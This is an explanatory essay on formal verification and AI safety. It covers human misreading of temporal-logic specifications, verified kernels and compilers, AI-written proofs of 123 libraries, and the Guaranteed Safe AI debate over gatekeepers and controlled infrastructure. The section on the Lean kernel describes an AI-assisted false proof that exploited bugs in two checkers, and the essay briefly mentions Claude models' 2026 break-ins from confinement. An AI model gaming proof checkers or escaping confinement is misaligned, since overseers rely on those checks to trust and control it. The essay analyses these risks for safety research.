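A safety proof helps only if it establishes the property people want, and a person has to judge whether it does. Researchers in formal methods often say that specifications in temporal logic are easy for people to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers published between 2012 and 2022 that made this claim, and found that none had tested it on anyone but the papers' own authors.

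Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. When translating short formulas into English, the researchers got 15% wrong and the students 23% to 24%. When translating English into formulas, the researchers got 28% wrong and the students 47%.

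The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Suppose an engineer wants a car to brake whenever an obstacle is near, and writes "if an obstacle is near, brake". In temporal logic, a formula without "always" applies only to the first moment of a run. A car that starts on an empty road satisfies this formula even if it later drives into a wall, and a verifier would correctly report that the property holds.

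Students also had trouble with "until". In temporal logic, "stay stopped until the light is green" implies that the light will eventually turn green, which it doesn't in everyday English. Half of the students in one group missed this.

Siu and colleagues gave 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, a harder and more realistic task. Each participant saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for the robots' movements. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits, as in "the height stays below 1.69 between times 470 and 491".

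On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications but wrong more often than right about those that allowed a losing plan, which is the worst mistake a safety reviewer can make.

Translating the symbols into English or drawing a decision tree didn't significantly help, although participants liked the English version best. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as highly confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

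Participants may have found one winning plan and stopped looking. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by requiring participants to draw three winning routes that met the specification before answering "valid", or a losing one before answering "invalid". For one group, software rejected any route that broke the specification. A control group answered without having to draw routes.

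| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

There were two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The differences in accuracy weren't significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With about 15 people in each group after exclusions, it could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 140 people per group.

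When a specification was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn routes that met it. They had understood the rules well enough to find winning routes but hadn't found a losing one. One participant had a better method: imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is how a verifier looks for a counterexample.

### Better ways to check a specification

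Software could do more of this searching. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating runs that barely meet the specification, because these are most likely to surprise people. The person would then judge a concrete run instead of a formula.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that learns a formula by asking a user to accept or reject runs. In its example, a user wants a robot to pick up and deliver items. The program's current guess is that a delivery must come at some point after every pickup. The program finds a run that this guess allows but another formula forbids, in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers once. The user rejects the run, so the guess must be wrong. The user never has to read a formula but does have to label each run correctly.

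Experts report that examples help them too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) turns dangerous driving situations from an international standard into formulas. The team had a background in logic but still found a tool that displays example runs useful for refining the formulas. This is one team's experience, not a controlled test.

Checking specifications matters more as language models begin to write them. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that one robot planner, which translates spoken-style instructions into logic, can claim to be correct only relative to its translation, so someone has to inspect the translation. Siu and colleagues' results suggest that many people would approve a faulty one.

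Researchers can test whether explanation tools help people by giving them a known goal. In one version of the study in *Distill* (2026), participants had to make a hospital robot bring ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor. The researchers could then compare each participant's final task with the assigned one.

### Lay people, short tasks and low stakes

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and most sessions lasted two hours or less. A trained operator might learn to use an explanation over several months. Expertise alone isn't enough, though, since the experts in Siu and colleagues' study were overconfident.

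A wrong answer usually cost participants a little money at most. Siu and colleagues paid 67 cents for each correct answer, whereas a safety engineer who approves a bad specification may lose their job or cause a death. Higher stakes would probably make people more careful, but could also make them more inclined to blame the machine.

Errors were also far more common than they would be in a safe system. The AI that judged hotel reviews was wrong 27% of the time. A supervisor whose system fails once in 10,000 decisions gets little practice at noticing failures and has good reason to stop looking for them, and an experiment with 14 decisions can't measure how such rare failures affect supervision.

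Finally, researchers often don't know whether the explanations they test are faithful. If an explanation produced by sampling doesn't help, people may have ignored it, or it may have been wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people a formula that described the model exactly. People still missed the model's mistake, which makes the result more troubling for supporters of proved explanations.

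### Testing explanations that come with proofs

The main experiments on VeriX and FAME measured how large the explanations were and how long they took to compute, and those on Fanoos used simulated users. It is still unclear whether a supervisor does better with a proved explanation than with an unproved one.

An experiment could use the car that brakes "if an obstacle is near and the gap is closing, or if there is a fault". One group of participants would get proved explanations, such as "near and closing". A second group would get explanations of the same length from a sampling method, some of them false, and a third would get none. All participants would then predict what the car does when one input changes.

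Some questions should check whether people misread the guarantee, since a proof does not prevent misreading. For example, someone who thinks the car brakes only when something is "near and closing" will wrongly predict that a car with a fault keeps going when the road is clear.

The test should also include bad decisions with correct explanations. If the car's sensor mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle, the car stops needlessly, but "near and closing" still correctly explains why it stopped. People who hear that an explanation has been proved correct may assume that the decision was right, so researchers would have to measure trust and accuracy separately.

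Researchers could plant a gap in a specification, such as a rule that covers pedestrians but not cyclists, and count how many reviewers find it with and without a tool that generates examples. The reviewers should be people who approve real systems, and most of the specifications they see should be sound, as they would be at work.

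## Case reports from verified software and the dispute over general-purpose AI

Programmers have been proving properties of ordinary software for decades, and that record shows how well proofs hold up in use. The code they proved correct has mostly been very reliable, and the bugs that did turn up were mainly in the specifications, the assumptions and the unproved code nearby. Language models have recently made such proofs much easier to write, which has intensified a dispute about whether proofs could also keep general-purpose AI safe. General-purpose AI refers to systems, such as large language models, that people can use for almost any task.

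### An operating system kernel and a compiler

An operating system's kernel controls the computer's memory and decides what every other program may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. The proof filled some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools, or about one working day per person for every two lines of verified C.

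The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. Researchers later extended the proof to the machine code that the processor runs, so it no longer assumed a correct compiler. In 2015 DARPA had professional hackers attack an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. They started with access to a part of its computer that did not control flight, and failed to reach the flight controls from there.

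A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. Xavier Leroy's CompCert compiler comes with a proof, which took several person-years, that the machine code behaves as the source code requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software proof. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs, and reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. The few wrong translations they found in CompCert came from parts that the proof didn't cover. They found none in the verified parts after about six years of processor time.

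Unlike a driverless car, a kernel or compiler does all its work inside a computer, so the developers on both projects could write down exactly what counts as correct.

### Bugs around the proof

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and keep them in agreement even if some fail. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the algorithms that keep the computers in agreement, which are hard to get right by hand. Most were in places where verified code met unverified code, such as the routines that read files and send messages. In one case, a server crashed when it tried to send a message too large for a single network packet, because the proof assumed a network without that limit.

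A few of the bugs were in the specifications or the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing toolkit that focused on the interfaces and assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Testing was still necessary, but the proofs had narrowed down where to test.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a recent case that fits the same pattern. The tester tried to break a version of the compression library zlib that comes with a proof in Lean, a proof assistant in which people write proofs for a computer to check. According to a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, 105 million test runs produced no memory errors in the application code. The tester found two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need.

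Specifications can also be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Symbolic Software (2026) reports such an error in a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. The library implements ML-KEM, a method for exchanging keys that should resist attack by quantum computers, and the formal specification had described one of its steps incorrectly since August 2024. A proof that the code matched the specification would have exposed the mismatch, but the developers had told their tool to assume that proof, while the project's status page listed the module as verified. (The two companies are in dispute about the library, and this is one side's account.)

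Case reports can't establish how often verified software fails. Researchers choose which systems to examine, and few people publish a search that found nothing.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Twenty person-years is far too much work for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification startup, on the project.

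The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library in the project already had at least one *harness*, a short program that passes an input to the library. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes how the team turned these tests into proofs:

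1. They compiled the library and its harness into one program, with extra checks that make it crash when it accesses memory it shouldn't, instead of silently corrupting data.
2. They derived a specification from the harness, which in essence requires that the program never crash on any input that meets the stated conditions.
3. Claude wrote a proof of this specification for the proof assistant Rocq.
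4. Rocq's kernel, the small part of the software that checks proofs, confirmed it.

Fuzzing only samples the possible inputs, while the proof covers every input that meets the conditions. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a harness calls into a library. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000, three times as many as the original seL4 proof. (Length is a poor measure of difficulty, because proofs that machines write tend to be long-winded.)

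When code has a bug, an attempt to prove it safe fails, and the place where it fails helps to locate the bug. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code. Some of these bugs had survived years of fuzzing:

- A counter in a decompression routine could fall below zero, after which the program might write outside its permitted memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 megabytes, on a machine with more than 2 gigabytes of memory.
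- One program read outside its permitted memory if file operations happened in a particular order.
- The widely used XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let a user get around a limit on loading files.

The image decoder shows the value of a proof particularly well, since fuzzers usually try small inputs in order to run quickly.

The library's guarantees cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, with all their code linked into one file and running on a mathematical model of Linux. The proofs exclude programs that do several things at once or run on an ordinary laptop's processor. Anthropic itself stresses that verified software can still contain bugs.

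A harness also uses a library in only one way. Suppose a file library offers the operations "open", "read" and "close", and the harness always calls them in that order. The proof then does not cover a program that opens two files at once. *Pre-QED* shows that such a proof can hold even when the library has bugs. Its remedy is a *verification harness*, which models every legal way of using the library. The paper supplies these for 29 libraries as open challenges, because proving them is much harder.

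"Never crashes" is also a modest requirement. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy it.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

When an AI writes millions of lines of proof that nobody will read, people's confidence in the proof rests on the program that checks it. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 is 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero described using AI to prove cryptographic code correct in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (May 2026). They wrote that the AI's output could not compromise soundness, because Lean's kernel checks every proof.

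Two months later the kernel accepted a false proof. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture concerns a simple procedure: halve a whole number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. It states that this always reaches 1. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean.)

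Lean proofs are expressions, and the kernel is supposed to check that every part of an expression is of the right kind, much as a spreadsheet might reject a date in a column of prices. For certain nested data types, the kernel built a simplified helper type that omitted any parameters the type's contents did not use, so it never checked what the proof had put in those positions. A proof could put something of the wrong kind there and establish "false", from which any statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

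Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda did not have this bug, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The proof exploited both bugs by using an expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect and the old version of nanoda accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

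Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. De Moura describes it as a programming mistake, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. Ordinary users were unlikely to trigger it by accident, because doing so required bypassing Lean's usual front end and sending definitions directly to the kernel. However, according to release notes from Lean (2026), the exploit worked even with "comparator", the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

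Earlier notes from Lean (2026) describe another kernel bug from that summer, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that appeared on screen with Lean's check marks. The proof exploited Lean's handling of text, outside the kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, including Isabelle, which the seL4 team used.

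Using two checkers is still worthwhile. After the Collatz incident, an OpenAI researcher used an AI to search Lean's kernel for other mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. But two checkers give the most protection when their errors are accidental. An AI that tries millions of proofs until both checkers accept one may find the rare invalid proof that neither rejects.

Lean's developers have responded by verifying the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, which is somewhat circular, but a bug in that kernel would matter only if this particular proof happened to rely on it. A second version, written in Rust, guards against faults in Lean's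 compiler. Users can now check a project with five kernels in one command, although de Moura warns that the outside checkers can't yet handle projects of more than ten million lines.

### What has become cheaper, and what hasn't

AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs, which used to be most of the work in verification. In mid-2025, language models still struggled with CLEVER, a set of problems that require a specification, a program and a proof in Lean (*May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). By September 2026, Claude could write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

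The savings on software look similar. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, a job that had taken three specialists five months. The company Theorem estimates that AI cut the time needed to translate 1,276 textbook statements and their proofs from Rocq to Lean from 2.75 person-years to two person-days, though the textbook had already supplied every statement.

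Someone still has to decide what an AI should prove about a program. Metz makes this point in *Cyber Defence* about &Truth, a startup whose founders include Clark Barrett, who helped develop the network verifier Reluplex. An application needs a formal specification before an AI can prove that the code meets it, and software is much messier than mathematics.

Another Anthropic experiment suggests how much difference a specification makes. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested ways of finding logic bugs, which break a rule about what a program should do without necessarily crashing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for 21 known bugs. By writing informal correctness proofs, Claude Mythos 5 found all 21 when the researchers told it the rule the code should obey, but only 8 when it had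 to infer the rule from the code. Ordinary code review found 20 with the rule and 11 without it. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training data, but that would have helped it in both conditions.

An AI can also write the specification, but then someone has to check that it means what people intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. The statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

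That mistake would be noticed quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A specification that is true but too weak can still be proved, so the mistake is easier to miss. Buzzard also looked at 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that "Lean checked the proof" could easily have assumed so.

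June Andronick and Klein, who both worked on seL4 and now run Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that automatic specifications may give developers a false sense of security. Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, adds that the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults by testing. People who buy verified software should therefore ask to see the specification and its assumptions before considering the length of the proof.

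### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want comparable assurance for AI systems that could cause disasters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* rates the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales of rigour:

- For world models, the scale starts with having none. Higher up come trained simulators that nobody can inspect, then models that experts can audit, and then models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
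- For specifications, it runs from none at all to a complete account of everything people want in every situation.
- For verifiers, it runs from no numerical guarantee, through tests and statistical estimates, to a proof.

A high rating on one scale can't make up for a low rating on another. For example, a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody can inspect gives little assurance about the real world.

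In the subtitle of *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that such systems are "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. They reason that no amount of intelligence lets a machine do something mathematically impossible.

Omohundro accepts that nobody is likely to verify a large language model directly. Instead, a *gatekeeper* between the model and the world would apply the idea of proof-carrying code to the model's actions, carrying out only those that come with a valid proof.

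Suppose a company asks an AI to free up space on its computers, and the AI proposes a program that deletes files. The gatekeeper could require a proof that the program deletes nothing outside a folder called "temporary", which is provable because a file system follows exact rules. The company would probably prefer a proof that the program deletes nothing anyone still needs, but no one can write that as a formula.

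### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs about software do not carry over to the threats that worry people most. Physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules for proving what will happen to a human body or a city. Even with perfect rules, engineers would need to measure the starting conditions far more precisely than they can. Dickson concludes that people can expect, at best, a guarantee about a rough approximation of the world over a short period.

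Specifying harm raises the same problem. To prove that a molecule will not hurt anyone, a verifier would need a formula for "hurt" that covers every organ and every way the molecule might break down. A harmless-looking program can also do damage by triggering a bug in someone else's server, and the specification can't describe that bug if nobody has found it yet.

Defenders of the approach reply that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a tank's temperature stays below 50 degrees can support a safety proof if the tank is safe at every temperature below 50. Engineers can leave unknown details unspecified as long as the model allows for every possibility.

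This works when the range of possibilities is narrow enough that the system can still do something useful. The imaginary braking car could allow for sheet ice by assuming that its brakes slow it by as little as 0.5 metres per second every second. It would then need 400 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. With 20 metres of clear road, it couldn't drive faster than about 16 kilometres per hour. A cautious model of a person reading a chatbot's messages may have to allow for almost any reaction, so a gatekeeper that required proof of no harm would block every message. Critics have asked defenders how they would model human psychology, and nobody seems to have a good answer.

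A second reply is to choose a property that is easier to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed controls on DNA synthesis machines, which someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a popular software-testing library, understood this as a demand for proof that each sequence is safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

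Omohundro answered that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it makes nothing else. That seems feasible, at least for the software, and it would be useful. But it leaves the judgement of what is harmful entirely to the board. Scientists often want a sequence that nobody has made before, and they would have to wait for the board to decide.

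Defenders also reply that a proof needn't cover the distant future. A gatekeeper can verify a few minutes of action at a time, monitor the model's assumptions and switch to a safe fallback if one fails. This helps with a power station, which operators can often shut down in time, but not with an action whose harm appears only after a long delay, such as releasing an organism.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

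Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally to the division into world model, specification and verifier. Proving an AI safe relative to a model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit", and someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

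The record of verified software supports a partial reply. In the three distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, proof had also moved the difficulty from the algorithms to the interfaces and assumptions. This helped greatly, because the interfaces were small enough for a targeted testing tool to find most of the remaining bugs. A written model also lets outsiders inspect and dispute each assumption separately. Threat modelling is still necessary, but it is easier when the assumptions are written down.

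However, the benefit depends on how large the remaining problem is. The RISC-V instruction set is a short, stable document that designers intend their chips to follow. No such document exists for the human body, so moving the difficulty into a model of the body may leave researchers with a problem as hard as the original one.

Critics also object to the plan to monitor the model's assumptions, arguing that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. The monitor is needed because every such guarantee depends on assumptions that may fail. The name "guaranteed safe" is therefore too strong, and some people who work on these methods accept that it is misleading.

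When advocates explain why the programme is feasible, they tend to describe closed, well-understood settings, such as railways or cryptographic code, but when they explain why it is important, they describe AI systems that talk to people, write software and do research. The critics' best point is that success in these closed settings is weak evidence that the programme would work for such AI systems.

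Omohundro argues instead that society needs proofs more than ever, because complex systems without them are very likely to have holes that increasingly capable AI will find. The bugs that Claude found in long-tested libraries support this claim about software, but they don't show that a proof is possible for every system that needs one. The bug in Lean's kernel also shows that the same AI tools can attack the software that checks proofs.

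Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people will be content with AI tools that only produce verified solutions. Machine learning outperforms hand-written software at many tasks, so a company that gives it up will lose to rivals. And anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and passing the answers to a robot. Omohundro answers that the robot, and the computers that run powerful AI, should carry out only actions that come with proofs. That would eventually require all powerful AI to run on controlled infrastructure, which is a political undertaking at least as large as the technical one.

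### What Safeguarded AI is funding

The largest practical test of these ideas may come from Safeguarded AI, a program that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. Its original goal was to build a gatekeeper, a system that would use world models and proofs to keep other AI agents safe in particular applications.

According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the £59 million programme now aims to demonstrate that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical software and machines. The agency is taking applications for cybersecurity projects. One part of the programme is building a platform where people can maintain world models and specifications and check proof certificates, and another covers practical applications.

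A third group of projects works on theory, designing a mathematical language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proofs about them. Some of the projects have closed, including one on the core representation and one on a learning-theoretic approach to AI safety, though they may have closed because their work was finished. Active projects include one at Oxford on certifying AI agents and one at Birmingham on certificates for systems that involve chance.

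In the current wording, AI is mostly a tool for verifying infrastructure. This is sensible, because AI has already verified software, and secure infrastructure would limit what a dangerous AI could do. But success would leave the critics' main objection unanswered, since verifying a power grid does not show whether the AI that verified it has safe goals.

### Code, plans and the AI itself

An AI company that advertises "provably safe AI" could mean a proof about the code its AI writes, the plan its AI proposes, or the AI itself. The evidence differs greatly among the three.

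People have proved properties of AI-written code, and have used AI to prove properties of existing code, at a scale that would have seemed impossible in 2024. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because each proof concerns one particular program. Such proofs could also strengthen the software that confines AI agents, within limits. For example, a proof would have prevented the Claude models' break-ins of 2026 only if it had also covered the faulty configuration.

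Proofs about plans and actions, such as those behind shields and reachable sets, have so far mostly concerned small or simulated worlds. An AI that books travel or manages a laboratory would need a world model that includes other people, and researchers have not yet shown that they can build one that is both sound and useful.

Proofs about trained networks still cover only narrow properties. Hatfield-Dodds considers verifying the weights of a model with a few billion parameters completely out of reach, and this criticism still holds for large language models. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to real models. That criticism is too strong, because a verifier can allow for rounding.

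Making proofs easier to write may help least with verifying the AI itself. An AI prover works well on a compression library because the programmer had a reason for each line, and the prover can reconstruct those reasons. A trained network may behave well on almost every input without any reason short enough to write down. Before starting such a proof for a general-purpose AI, someone would also have to define mathematically what the AI must never do.
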